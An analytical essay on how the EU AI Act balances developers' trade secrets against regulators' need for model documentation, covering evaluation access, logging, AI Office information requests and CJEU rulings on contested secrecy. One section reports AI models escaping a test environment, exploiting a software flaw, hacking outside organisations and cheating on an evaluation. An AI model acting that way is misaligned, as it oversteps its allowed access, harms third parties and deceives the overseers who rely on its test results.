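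The final rules, adopted by the European Commission in July 2026, partly address this concern. The Commission must consider an expert's previous appointments and any contracts with developers over at least the past 12 months. A developer may submit reasoned observations about the expert's independence. However, the rules do not forbid an expert from evaluating two rival developers, and a ban would make evaluators harder to find if few people can do the work.

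CCIA Europe also feared that a developer under investigation could read a competitor's secrets in the Commission's case file. BSA (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, similarly said that source code could end up with competitors, and asked the Commission to delete it from the list of things evaluators may see. Deleting it would have achieved little, because Article 92(3) of the Act itself mentions source code and the Commission's rules cannot narrow the Act.

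The developers' argument is strongest for the parts of the file worth copying, such as the data filtering rules, the training methods and the reasons behind design choices. It also applies to an unusual architecture if the developer describes it in enough detail for someone to build it. The argument is weak for the number of parameters, which the companies put high on their list. A rival who knows that a model has 400 billion parameters can estimate roughly what it costs to run, but can't work out how to make one. Some developers advertise the figure, and the form's example of a model name, "Llama 3.1-405B", includes it.

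The argument does not apply to the licence, the release date, the acceptable-use policy or the types of input a model takes, because customers already have these. It also does not apply to facts that a developer has published in a model card, the document many companies release with a model to describe its abilities, tests and limits. But publication ends secrecy only for what was published. If a developer reports in a model card that its model scored 80% on a test of chemistry knowledge but leaves out how it wrote the questions, that method could still be a trade secret.

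The developers ask to withhold too much about test results. The regulator file must include these results, so the "general statement" proposed in the joint paper would probably not satisfy the Act. It would also do little to help an official find out whether a model is safe.

The competitive argument is a much better reason to limit the documentation given to downstream providers, and to set strict rules for experts, than to limit what the AI Office receives. The AI Office does not sell models, so its officials have no use for a training recipe except to supervise the company that wrote it, and a confidential handover leaves the trade secret intact. A leak could still happen, and the developer would bear most of the loss, but none of the companies' submissions on the Code or on the evaluation rules cites a case in which a regulator leaked a developer's documents to a competitor.

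### What lawsuits and copying attempts show

Companies have gone to court over these secrets, which is some evidence that they are valuable. In *The New York Times v. OpenAI and Microsoft*, the newspaper wants to see training data and model documentation to prove that OpenAI trained its models on Times articles. Maienza reports that OpenAI has answered that these are core trade secrets. The dispute shows that OpenAI will fight to keep such records from an opponent, but not that the records meet the legal test, because a defendant in a copyright case also has reason to withhold records that might prove the claim. The Times is also a very different recipient from the AI Office, because it is suing OpenAI for its own benefit, while a regulator asks on the public's behalf and under a statutory duty of confidentiality.

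A dispute between two developers is better evidence of what rivals want. xAI sued OpenAI in a federal court in California in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had recruited its staff to obtain source code and other secrets. In February 2026 the judge dismissed the first version of the complaint but allowed xAI to file another. The complaint had described what departing employees did but included too little about what OpenAI itself did. Even if every allegation were true, engineers changing jobs would have taken the secrets with them. That risk exists with or without the AI Act, and it is relevant to disclosure to a regulator only to the extent that officials and outside experts also change jobs.

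Rivals also copy models through distillation, in which a company sends a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. If that is right, competitors will go to considerable trouble to save themselves development work.

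However, a rival can distill a model with only access to the product and none of the documents that the Act requires. This slightly weakens the developers' case, since a rival who can learn so much from the outputs has less to gain from the documentation. A rival would still gain more from having both the outputs and the documentation, because a training recipe could help it improve on what the model can already do. A developer's account of how it detects distillation would also be useful to the people it is trying to stop, which makes disclosing it a security problem rather than a competition problem.

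### The security argument

The security argument applies whether or not the information is a trade secret. A court might doubt that an unrepaired flaw in a model's safeguards has the commercial value the Trade Secrets Directive requires, but malicious users who learned of the flaw could still exploit it. Developers who want to protect such information therefore have a stronger case if they cite public security, which Article 78 lists separately from trade secrets.

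One version of the argument is that states and criminals would have more reason to attack the AI Office than to attack any single developer, because a breach of the Office might expose several companies' designs, safeguards and known weaknesses at once.

The Act limits the danger of theft because each company keeps the documentation it prepares for regulators until the AI Office asks for it. But the Office will still accumulate sensitive material. Microsoft noted in an April 2025 paper that signatories to the code of practice submit a safety and security report to the Office when they put a model with systemic risk on the market. Those reports would cover the most capable models, which would interest a thief most.

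The other version of the argument is about details that would directly help an attacker. The joint paper objects to disclosing where a company keeps its model weights and where its data centres are, since a burglar or a hostile state could use the locations. Both that paper and Microsoft's February paper use the term "information hazards", meaning knowledge that causes harm by spreading, though neither gives an example. One would be a record of adversarial testing that lists the prompts that got a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. Anyone who stole the list could try the prompts, and some would work if the developer had not yet fixed the problem.

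The security argument covers a different part of the documentation from the competitive one. It is strong for adversarial tests, descriptions of safeguards and reports of serious incidents. It hardly applies to the share of a model's training data that came from licensed books, which would interest a publisher or a rival but would not help anyone attack the model. Training methods fall in between. They would not help an attacker either, but a hostile government trying to build its own powerful model would want them as much as any competitor would.

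Model weights are the most disputed issue, but the documentation for regulators does not contain them, so someone who stole it could not run the model. The Commission can seek access to the weights only when it evaluates a model under Article 92, either because the documents were not enough to assess compliance or because it is investigating systemic risks.

BSA makes the best case against access to a model's weights. Anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model for another purpose, which is far more power than an inspector needs. Regulators elsewhere tell developers to guard the weights closely, so demanding access to them conflicts with that advice. If the EU makes such demands, governments with weaker security or less respect for the law may make them too. The Code does not require signatories to give evaluators the weights. BSA wants the Commission to test models either through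 an API (an interface that lets software send questions to a model), with every use recorded, or in a secure environment that the developer controls.

As evidence, BSA cites a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND that catalogued 38 ways to attack the systems holding a model's weights. The study supports the premise that weights are a target, but it does not show that the Commission would be worse at protecting them than the developers are. The developers have an obvious interest in that question.

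The draft rules would have let the European Commission demand "all levels of access granted to employees". The business association AI & Partners called this standard inconsistent because it would vary from one company to the next, according to PPC Land (2026). The Commission kept that phrase in the final text, along with access to source code and weights and the power to modify the state of the system during a test, but added that access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". AI & Partners had asked for a stricter test, under which access would have to be "necessary and proportionate" to those objectives.

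The rules on logging are harder to defend. The Commission may require a developer to disable any logs that could track the Commission's access to the model, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. CCIA Europe objected that companies use logs to detect intruders, and that the Act obliges developers of models with systemic risk to maintain adequate cybersecurity. If a thief stole an evaluator's password during a test while the logs were off, the developer might never learn that the thief had accessed the model or what they had copied.

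The Commission also has a good reason to disable logs, because a developer that could watch the tests would learn what the evaluators look for and could adjust the model to pass. BSA suggested a logging protocol that both sides agree in advance, and CCIA Europe suggested a controlled environment that keeps the logs running. Either looks better than switching the logs off. For instance, an independent custodian could hold them until the evaluation ended, so that the developer could check for intruders afterwards without watching the tests. The final rules permit this, because they allow the Commission to disable logs but do not require it to.

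A regulator cannot check safeguards it is not allowed to examine, and this objection applies to the security argument as a whole. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, supported the Commission's broad powers, including access to weights and hosting infrastructure, because it wanted evaluations to be rigorous and independent. A developer's own assurance that its safeguards work is a poor substitute for independent evaluation, particularly when a failure would harm people outside the company.

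The risk of theft is a good reason to make fewer copies and to control where they are kept. The developers' case would be considerably stronger if the AI Office could not adequately protect the material it holds. But much of the risk comes from moving the material rather than from letting an official see it. Each decision requesting access must specify the conditions, so the Commission could agree to examine the weights on the developer's own machines, though the rules don't require it to do so.

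## The case for giving regulators full detail

The main argument for giving the AI Office full detail is that developers test their own models and write their own accounts of the results, so an official who sees only what a company chooses to report has no way to check it. Safety organisations made this argument in an open letter to the EU's heads of government, which Uuk (2026) summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Three non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, organised the letter, and its signatories include two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' self-declarations, and that the EU should become able to verify these, for example by checking the computing power a developer used and its evaluation results.

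The people at risk also can't protect themselves by choosing a different supplier. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists the harms that led to the extra duties for models with systemic risk, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of human control. If an AI agent attacks a hospital's computers, the hospital may have no contract with the agent's developer, and so no contractual right to ask how the developer tested the agent.

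### What a summary would hide

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer's count of these operations therefore helps determine whether the extra duties in Article 55 apply, which gives a developer close to the threshold a reason to undercount.

An official who knows the model's size and the amount of training data can check the figure. For a model that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, researchers use a rule of thumb:

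training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. If a model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the result is 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24, just under the threshold. If the developer gives only a size range of 100 to 500 billion parameters, the kind of range the developers' joint paper of 2025 proposed, the result could be anywhere from 9 × 10^24 to 4.5 × 10^25, so the official can't tell whether the model is above the threshold.

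The official can make a second estimate from the hardware. Suppose the developer used 10,000 chips for 60 days, and each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. That comes to about 2 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the first result. The official can then ask the developer to explain this specific gap, which may have an innocent cause, such as failed runs included in the 60 days.

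Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each piece of text, and for these the official has to put the number of parameters used, not the total, into the formula. The Code of Practice's documentation form may be too great a concession to developers here, because it allows a brief, general description of architecture that could fit both these models and those that use all their parameters.

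Evaluation results are even easier to misread without the method behind them. Suppose two developers each test a model on 100 hacking tasks. One allows a single attempt at each task and reports a success rate of 5%. The other allows ten attempts and reports 40%. The two models could be identical, because a model with a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, chance of succeeding at least once in ten. An attacker can usually try more than once, so a regulator who saw only the 5% figure would underestimate the risk.

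The official would also need to know which tools the model had, whether its safeguards were switched on and whether the tasks had appeared in its training data. The "general statement" on testing that the joint paper proposed could leave out all of this. The regulator file for a model without systemic risk could leave it out too, and the AI Office would then have to ask for it.

Detail makes a false file easier to detect. The more detail a company gives, the more its account has to agree with its logs, its chip records and what its engineers remember, and an evaluator can repeat a test that the file describes precisely. A detailed file can still be false, because a company could invent the number of attempts at a test as easily as the score.

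The verification argument is weaker for the training recipe, the part of the file that developers have most reason to protect. Officials can usually judge what a model does without knowing which data mixtures the developer tried and dropped. But if a developer claims that its model is safe because it removed dangerous biology papers from the training data, the filter is a safeguard as well as a trade secret. The AI Office cannot assess that claim without knowing what the filter removed and how much it missed.

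### The information requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules on models. The date comes from Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer who acts as the EU representative of model developers, so he was well placed to know. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, places the requests in the same week. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a Spanish blog post, gives 1 September, but that was the day the Commission confirmed the requests at a press briefing.

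More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Euractiv gives the same figure for the copyright requests alone. Both can be right if the Commission asked most recipients about copyright and a smaller group about security, possibly as well as copyright. The Commission has not named the recipients and, according to TIC's en la Web, explained that these were only requests for information.

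The copyright questions went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training content or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, as Mätzler reports. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, described the security questions to Euractiv. The Commission wanted to know:

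- how developers protect their models, both online and physically, against theft by people or by AI;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

On this account, the AI Office asked how companies guard, test and monitor their models, and did not ask for training recipes. That offers some reassurance to developers who feared the Commission would start by collecting the secrets that are easiest to copy, although the Commission has not published the questions. If the account is right, the August requests are weak evidence that regulators need training recipes. They support the narrower claim that regulators need detailed accounts of safety and security practices, which are sensitive mainly because an attacker could use them.

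Virkkunen also told Euractiv that the Commission had left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them for months. This gives companies a reason to share information early, since answering informal questions well may help them avoid a formal demand. According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a request can expect another, then a fine.

### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

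Two incidents from the summer of 2026 gave the AI Office a more urgent reason to ask for detail. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that they did it to cheat on the evaluation they were taking. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

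The OpenAI incident shows why a test score is hard to interpret without a record of how the model got it. A model can get an excellent score by cheating, and a regulator who received only the score could mistake the cheating for skill. The regulator would need the logs of what the model did during the test, or at least a full description of them.

Accounts differ on how the EU learned of the hack. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act. Both could be true if the notification came after the blog post or reached only the AI Office. In either case, the company wrote the first account of its own failure.

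Both companies then gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, as Euronews reported on 14 October and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed. This is the best evidence so far for the regulators' case, because it comes from a real investigation of two companies that were under intense public scrutiny and had strong reasons to look cooperative. It doesn't show that either company was hiding trade secrets. The gaps may have existed because the companies had not finished their own inquiries, or because nobody had yet asked the right questions. The AI Office is also judging its own need for information, and outsiders can't read the documents to check its judgment.

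Independent experts on the AI Act's Scientific Panel, which advises the AI Office, helped to write the questions and held a special meeting on the incidents on 9 October. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the two companies had to report every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain how they had changed their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor, as Uuk noted in November.

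Public documents are least useful for questions about the full set of incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of an incident that had outside victims, who could have spoken up themselves. If a model escaped its test environment and did no visible damage, only the developer would know. Officials need internal incident records from several developers, in comparable form, to know whether containment fails once a year or once a week.

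On 4 December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission was planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly before the end of the month. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said that the Commission had so far only sent information requests and was assessing the replies. It had therefore not formally opened a case against either company, and neither had been found to have broken the Act.

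The investigations may run into a legal obstacle, because the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers conclude that they fall outside the Act. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around this by treating the incidents as failures of risk assessment. Under either view, the facts needed to decide the matter are in the developers' records. The Commission would need to know which version of a model escaped, whether customers were already using that version or a close relative, and what the company had written about the risk beforehand. The exemption, if it applies, would be a reason not to punish the companies, but officials can hardly establish that it applies without seeing some of this evidence.

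### How much developers publish voluntarily

If companies already published most of what a regulator needs, the AI Office would have less reason to demand more. The best-known measure of how much they publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a Stanford-led team has compiled since 2023. "Foundation model" is the researchers' term for roughly what the Act calls a general-purpose AI model. Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's founders, also helped write the transparency chapter of the Code, so the two projects are not entirely independent.

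The index scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company discloses how much computing power it used to train its main model. Each satisfactory disclosure earns one point. The questions cover how the company built the model, the model itself, and its distribution and use.

| Edition | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
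| December 2025 | 13 | 40 |

In the December 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and how people use their models and with what effects.

The fall from 58 to 40 probably exaggerates the decline. The researchers rewrote many of the questions for 2025, adding some on how companies acquire data and monitor use, and they scored several companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. A company could therefore lose points without withdrawing anything it had published. Still, an average of 40 means that companies leave a lot unpublished, including details about data and computing power that Annex XI requires in the regulator file. For many models, an official who relied on public sources could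 not calculate the number of operations used in training.

The scores don't measure what companies have given to regulators in confidence. A company with 14 points could have given the AI Office a complete and accurate file, and IBM's 95 points don't prove that its file is good. The index mainly measures whether a company discloses something, and a point for disclosure doesn't mean the information is true. Confidential reporting could even lower scores if companies decide that telling the AI Office is enough and publish less.

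Legal duties don't guarantee disclosure either. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, reported on 7 August that it had found 39 of the required public summaries of training content and believed 20 were missing, after leaving out models whose developers have until 2027. The count is preliminary, and a missing summary may reflect a dispute about whether the Act covers the model. But if about a third of the expected summaries were missing when enforcement began, it is hard to argue that regulators can rely on developers to volunteer more sensitive material.

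### Whether the AI Office can use what it asks for

Developers can reply that a small office doesn't have time to read so much detail, so supplying it doesn't make anyone safer and still exposes the developer to the risk of a leak.

The AI Office is small for its task. About 40 people supervise the safety of models from companies that can each assign far more engineers to a single release. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in the AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan put the unit at 36 people in late July 2026. The two figures may come from different dates or ways of counting, but the difference hardly matters to the comparison with companies.

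The Commission has help from a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, whose fields include frontier AI, engineering and technical auditing, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The experts have signed declarations of confidentiality, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Most have university jobs, however, so they add less capacity than 60 full-time inspectors would. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports the Commission.

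The EU plans to expand its capacity to test AI models, but the added capacity won't be ready for the first cases. Shortly before enforcement began, Virkkunen announced in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that the EU would invite bids for the expansion, especially in cybersecurity, and aimed to have it working by 2027. Until then, the AI Office will depend heavily on documents, so their quality matters more.

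The objection is a good argument against collecting every developer's complete file. Forty people could not read them all carefully, and a store of unread files would attract thieves. The Act already discourages such collection by leaving each file with its developer until an authority has a specific need for it.

Officials' limited time is a poor argument for summaries. A short, vague answer often takes more of an official's time than a long, precise one because it leads to another round of questions, as the voluntary documents from OpenAI and Anthropic did. The number of attempts behind an evaluation score fits on one line and takes seconds to read. Without it, an official might spend weeks rerunning the test or reach the wrong conclusion about which model is more dangerous.

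Software can also help a small team search long documents. Officials could use an AI model for this, but they would have to run it on machines the Commission controls. Otherwise, they might send one developer's secrets to another developer's servers.

A small office therefore does best when it asks narrow questions and gets complete answers. To check whether a model is above the systemic-risk threshold, it can ask for the exact parameter count, the number of training tokens and the chip records, without asking for the data mixture. After a containment failure, it can ask only for the logs of the tests in which the model escaped. An official has to understand how a model works to know which details matter, so technical staff are useful for writing the requests as well as reading the replies.

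## The case for having an authority test each secrecy claim

Some legal scholars accept that a model's documentation can contain trade secrets, but argue that a company's claim alone is not enough to establish that it does. They think the company should have to prove its claim to a public authority, which would then decide who may see the information and in what form.

Margoni and King have worked this out in most detail for the AI Act, under the name "authority-mediated trade secrecy". They propose three principles:

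- No automatic exemption. A developer cannot leave something out just by citing Article 78. It must show that disclosure would reveal a trade secret in the legal sense and that keeping it secret is necessary.
- Independent verification. The AI Office or a national authority evaluates each claim and gives a reasoned decision, which can go to court.
- Minimum intelligibility. Even if the authority upholds the claim, the developer still owes a general account that outsiders can understand, covering the categories and sources of the data, its period and its languages.

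To reduce disputes, Margoni and King borrow an idea from the legal scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri, that a company can remove the context that makes information valuable and disclose the rest. For example, a developer could list its data sources without the proportions in which it mixed them. A publisher could then check whether its website was on the list, but a rival wouldn't learn the proportions.

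Margoni and King expect most secrecy claims about training datasets to fail, partly because much of the data comes from public sources. They also cite the legal scholar Tanya Aplin, who holds that trade-secret law presupposes information that is structured, identifiable and generated by humans. The requirement of human generation is doubtful, since none of the Trade Secrets Directive's three conditions concerns who or what produced the information. A developer that spent heavily on generating synthetic data could reasonably claim it as a secret.

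They make an exception for specialised datasets that a company has compiled and guarded, such as industrial drawings or logs of how people use a product. This exception could be large. It might cover a chatbot company's private record of its users' conversations, and few rivals could assemble anything similar.

Even if the law protects few datasets as trade secrets, companies may still claim protection for many. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) describes xAI's attempt to overturn a Californian law that makes developers publish high-level information about their training data. The case falls under American law, but it shows that a developer may claim secrecy even for a general description.

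Keller and Aplin's *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency* (2026) shares the aim but is more concerned with the public. According to Margoni and King, a draft circulated in 2024 argued for "targeted transparency", in which the law fits each disclosure to a purpose and a recipient, and recommended placing independent bodies between companies' claims to secrecy and the public's claims to know.

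If a developer trained its model on licensed medical scans, the public might learn only that the data included licensed medical images. A hospital software firm would also learn the types of scan and the patients' age groups, and the AI Office could see the exact composition of the dataset.

In the published article, Keller and Aplin also argue against the simpler solution of removing trade-secret protection wherever the public interest is strong. They expect such exceptions to be uncertain, too broad and ineffective. They prefer to involve third parties in the process and make some of them stewards of the public interest.

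### The credit-scoring case

Margoni and King rely mainly on the 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice of the EU in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

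The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to give CK that information. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her anything more, and lost in October 2019. But Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the decision, refused because it considered that the company had told her enough, although the company had added nothing since the decision. CK sued again, and the Vienna administrative court asked the Court of Justice how to deal with the trade-secret claim.

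The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied, in a form CK could understand. Sending her a complex formula would not be enough. If the company believed the explanation contained trade secrets, it had to give the "allegedly protected information" to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh both sides' interests and decide how much CK could see. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to information if disclosing it would compromise a trade secret, because national law cannot decide the outcome of that weighing in advance.

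The facts of CK's case support independent checks. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the company's account was wrong. The score the company gave CK indicated very good credit, yet the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. An authority that took the secrecy claim on trust would have had little chance of finding out why the two differed.

Margoni and King read the judgment to mean that only authorities and courts may decide whether a trade-secret claim is valid. That is a fair inference, but the Court's answer goes further in one respect because it was about weighing interests. An authority might find that the scoring method is a genuine secret and still let CK see part of it. The duty to explain things intelligibly comes from the GDPR's transparency rules, so it does not automatically apply to an AI model's documentation.

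Gauci overstates the ruling in *Secrecy Without Oversight*. He writes that the company had also refused information to Austria's financial regulator, and that the Court treated the place where a model has its effects as decisive. The judgment contains neither point.

### The Polish water contract

The other ruling, the Court of Justice of the EU's *C-54/21 Antea Polska and Others v. Państwowe Gospodarstwo Wodne Wody Polskie* (2022), is closer to the AI Office's situation because it concerns documents that a public authority already holds. Poland's water management authority had invited bids for work on the environmental management of river basins. It based 40% of the score on price and 60% on the quality of the proposed design and working method. Antea offered a lower price than the winner, CDM Smith, but scored lower on quality. It asked to see its competitors' proposals, lists of experts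 and past projects, which the authority had agreed to treat as trade secrets.

The Court held on 17 November 2022 that an authority cannot automatically accept a winning bidder's secrecy claims. The authority must require the bidder to show that the information is confidential, and must give reasons if it accepts the claim. It must also give the losing bidder the "essential content" of the information in neutral form, as far as it can without exposing the details that deserve protection. This may be a summary or a non-confidential version that the winner prepares. (Margoni and King's footnotes misdate both rulings, to February 2024 and April 2022.)

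The Court applied this differently to different parts of the bids. A company's past projects are not normally secret, so it cannot withhold the whole list. The names of its experts might deserve protection if the team itself had commercial value. A design might also deserve protection because rivals could reuse it in later bids, but the losing bidder still had to learn its essential content.

The ruling also protects companies, so it is less one-sided than Margoni and King's account suggests. The Court said that bidders must be able to give an authority relevant information without fear that the authority will pass on anything damaging. It also held that a national law cannot require publication of everything except trade secrets, because other information may also deserve protection. The procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells says the public buyer has to mediate a clash of private interests.

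This part of the ruling weakens Margoni and King's argument that "confidential business information" in the AI Act should mean only trade secrets. If the Court read the AI Act as it read the procurement directive, an authority might have to uphold a developer's secrecy claim even if the information was not a trade secret.

### How the Data Act handles a refusal

The EU's Data Act, Regulation (EU) 2023/2854, already has a procedure for contested trade secrets. It gives users of connected products, such as cars and industrial machines, a right to the data they generate. According to recital 31, as reproduced by the data-protection consultancy DATUREX, the company holding the data cannot normally refuse a request solely because some of the data is a trade secret. The company and the user must first try to agree on measures to keep the secret safe.

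According to the law firm Hannes Snellman, the company may withhold the data or suspend sharing if it and the user cannot agree on confidentiality measures, or if the user ignores those measures or undermines confidentiality. An outright refusal is harder to justify, because the company has to show that disclosure is highly likely to cause it serious economic damage despite the measures. Recital 31 describes this damage as "serious and irreparable economic loss". The company can refuse only in exceptional circumstances, and only for the specific data in question.

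In each case, the company must promptly give the user its reasons in writing and notify the national authority. The user can then complain to the authority, according to the law firm Freshfields. The authority decides whether sharing must start or resume, and on what conditions, according to Hannes Snellman's *The Data Act and Trade Secrets*, which was based on the provisional agreement on the law. The two sides can also agree to take the dispute to a settlement body. Germany's regulator has published forms for companies to report refusals, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating data* (2026).

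Margoni and King think the Data Act's arrangement "maps neatly" onto their model. It puts an authority in charge of disputes, but the company makes the first decision, and the user may have to go without the data until the authority rules. Dun & Bradstreet, by contrast, had to give the disputed information to an authority or court as soon as it claimed protection. The Data Act's approach needs fewer officials, because many refusals will never lead to a complaint, but it is worse for a user who needs the data quickly or can't afford a dispute.

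Authorities under the Data Act also have a narrower question to decide, because the Act protects legally defined trade secrets and not confidential information in general (Taylor Wessing, *Protecting trade secrets under the EU Data Act*). If the AI Act borrowed the procedure, officials would have to work out what "confidential business information" means as well.

### What carries over to the AI Act

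Neither ruling concerned the AI Act, and both depended on the rights of the person asking. CK had a right of access to information about a decision that affected her. Antea had a right to challenge the award of a contract, and could not use that right without knowing something about the winning bid. Margoni and King write mainly about the public summary of training content, where the comparison with these rulings works best. Under Recital 107 of the AI Act, the summary should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to enforce their rights.

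| | Public summary | Regulator file | Downstream file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs the information | Copyright holders and others with legitimate interests | The authority itself | Firms building on the model |
| Must the developer prove a secrecy claim? | Yes, by analogy with both rulings | Yes, if an outsider seeks the file | Probably |
| Does the recipient get at least a general account? | Yes, from the Act's own wording | An outsider would need a right of their own | Yes, from the Act's own wording |

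In the credit-scoring case, the Court sent the disputed information to an authority because someone else wanted it. For the regulator file, Article 53(1)(a) of the AI Act already requires developers to provide the file to the authority on request. Making the AI Office rule on a secrecy claim before it received the document would also be circular, since officials would have to read the disputed passage to judge the claim.

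The test becomes useful later, when someone outside the authority wants the document, and the Polish case is then the better guide. The Court based the duty to give reasons on the general principle of good administration, which also binds the Commission, so the AI Office should not accept a "confidential" label as proof of secrecy. The duty to hand over the essential content is harder to apply here, because it protected a losing bidder's right to go to court, and a rival laboratory that is only curious about a competitor's training methods has no such right.

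A downstream firm is in a stronger position than an outsider, because Article 53(1)(b) entitles it to documentation. Its position is weaker than CK's was, because its interest is usually commercial and the same provision also protects the developer's trade secrets. That protection covers only actual trade secrets, so a developer that claims one should still have to justify withholding an item listed in Annex XII.

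Developers and downstream firms deal with each other without an official involved. Article 89 of the AI Act lets a downstream firm complain that a developer has broken the rules, but the Act does not require a developer that withholds information to refuse in writing and notify the authority, as the Data Act requires of data holders. A firm may therefore receive incomplete documentation with no explanation. Adding those two requirements would be a modest reform and would probably help downstream firms more than a general principle of transparency.

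Minimum intelligibility transfers more easily, because the downstream file must already give firms a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. A developer whose filter removed most legal documents in Maltese might be able to keep the filtering rules secret, but it should still tell a firm building a tool for Maltese lawyers that the model was trained on very little of this text.

### Delay, capacity and mistakes

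Testing each claim takes time. CK won a final decision in October 2019, but her case was still unresolved more than five years later, when the Court of Justice explained how to apply the law and the case returned to Vienna. A developer may replace a model several times in that period. Part of the delay came from the city council's refusal to enforce the decision, and the Court also suspended the case for about 14 months to await a related judgment. Later cases can use the Court's answer, but they could still take years if the parties appeal.

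Gauci proposes giving a company 30 days to substantiate its secrecy claim, after which the regulator would automatically get access to the information in a secure environment. This would suit disputes over what a regulator may see, because the information would remain confidential. The same rule should not apply to disclosure to a competitor, since a company that missed the deadline through a clerical error could lose the secret for good.

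The second problem is that authorities may have too few qualified people. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicted that the credit-scoring ruling would further burden supervisory authorities and raise questions about when and how companies should consult them. Margoni and King also warn that administrative capacity could become the bottleneck. Under their proposal, developers would submit a declaration for each claimed secret. If 30 developers each claimed 20 secrets, the AI Office would have to assess 600 declarations with a safety unit of about 40 people who must also investigate incidents.

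The AI Office could avoid most of this work by testing a claim only when someone asks for the information. Requiring precise claims would also help, because a company that must explain why each passage is valuable has less reason to mark the whole file as secret. Margoni and King suggest a public register of anonymised decisions, so that authorities in different countries treat similar claims alike. This could save effort, but so few companies build the largest models that readers might guess whose secret an entry described. Entries would therefore have to be vague, which would make them less useful as precedents.

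More staff would not entirely solve the problem that Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan (2025) describe in *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox*. It is hard to know whether a trade secret deserves protection without first revealing it, and they doubt that legal tests or costly procedures can do much to separate harmful secrets from beneficial ones. Showing the secret to an official in confidence deals with the first difficulty, but the official must still judge whether the secret is harmful. A filter that removes evidence of a medicine's side effects could be secret, valuable and carefully guarded, and so pass the trade-secret test. The authority therefore also has to weigh the harm of keeping it secret, as the Court of Justice required in CK's case, which is much harder than checking those three conditions.

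The strongest reason for caution is that a court can order disclosure later if an authority wrongly upholds a secrecy claim, but it cannot make a rival forget a training recipe that the authority wrongly disclosed. The authority should therefore wait before disclosing a disputed passage, so that the developer has time to ask a court to block the disclosure. In the meantime, the authority can release a summary or the parts that nobody disputes. The Commission already has a procedure for testing secrecy claims over documents in its case files.

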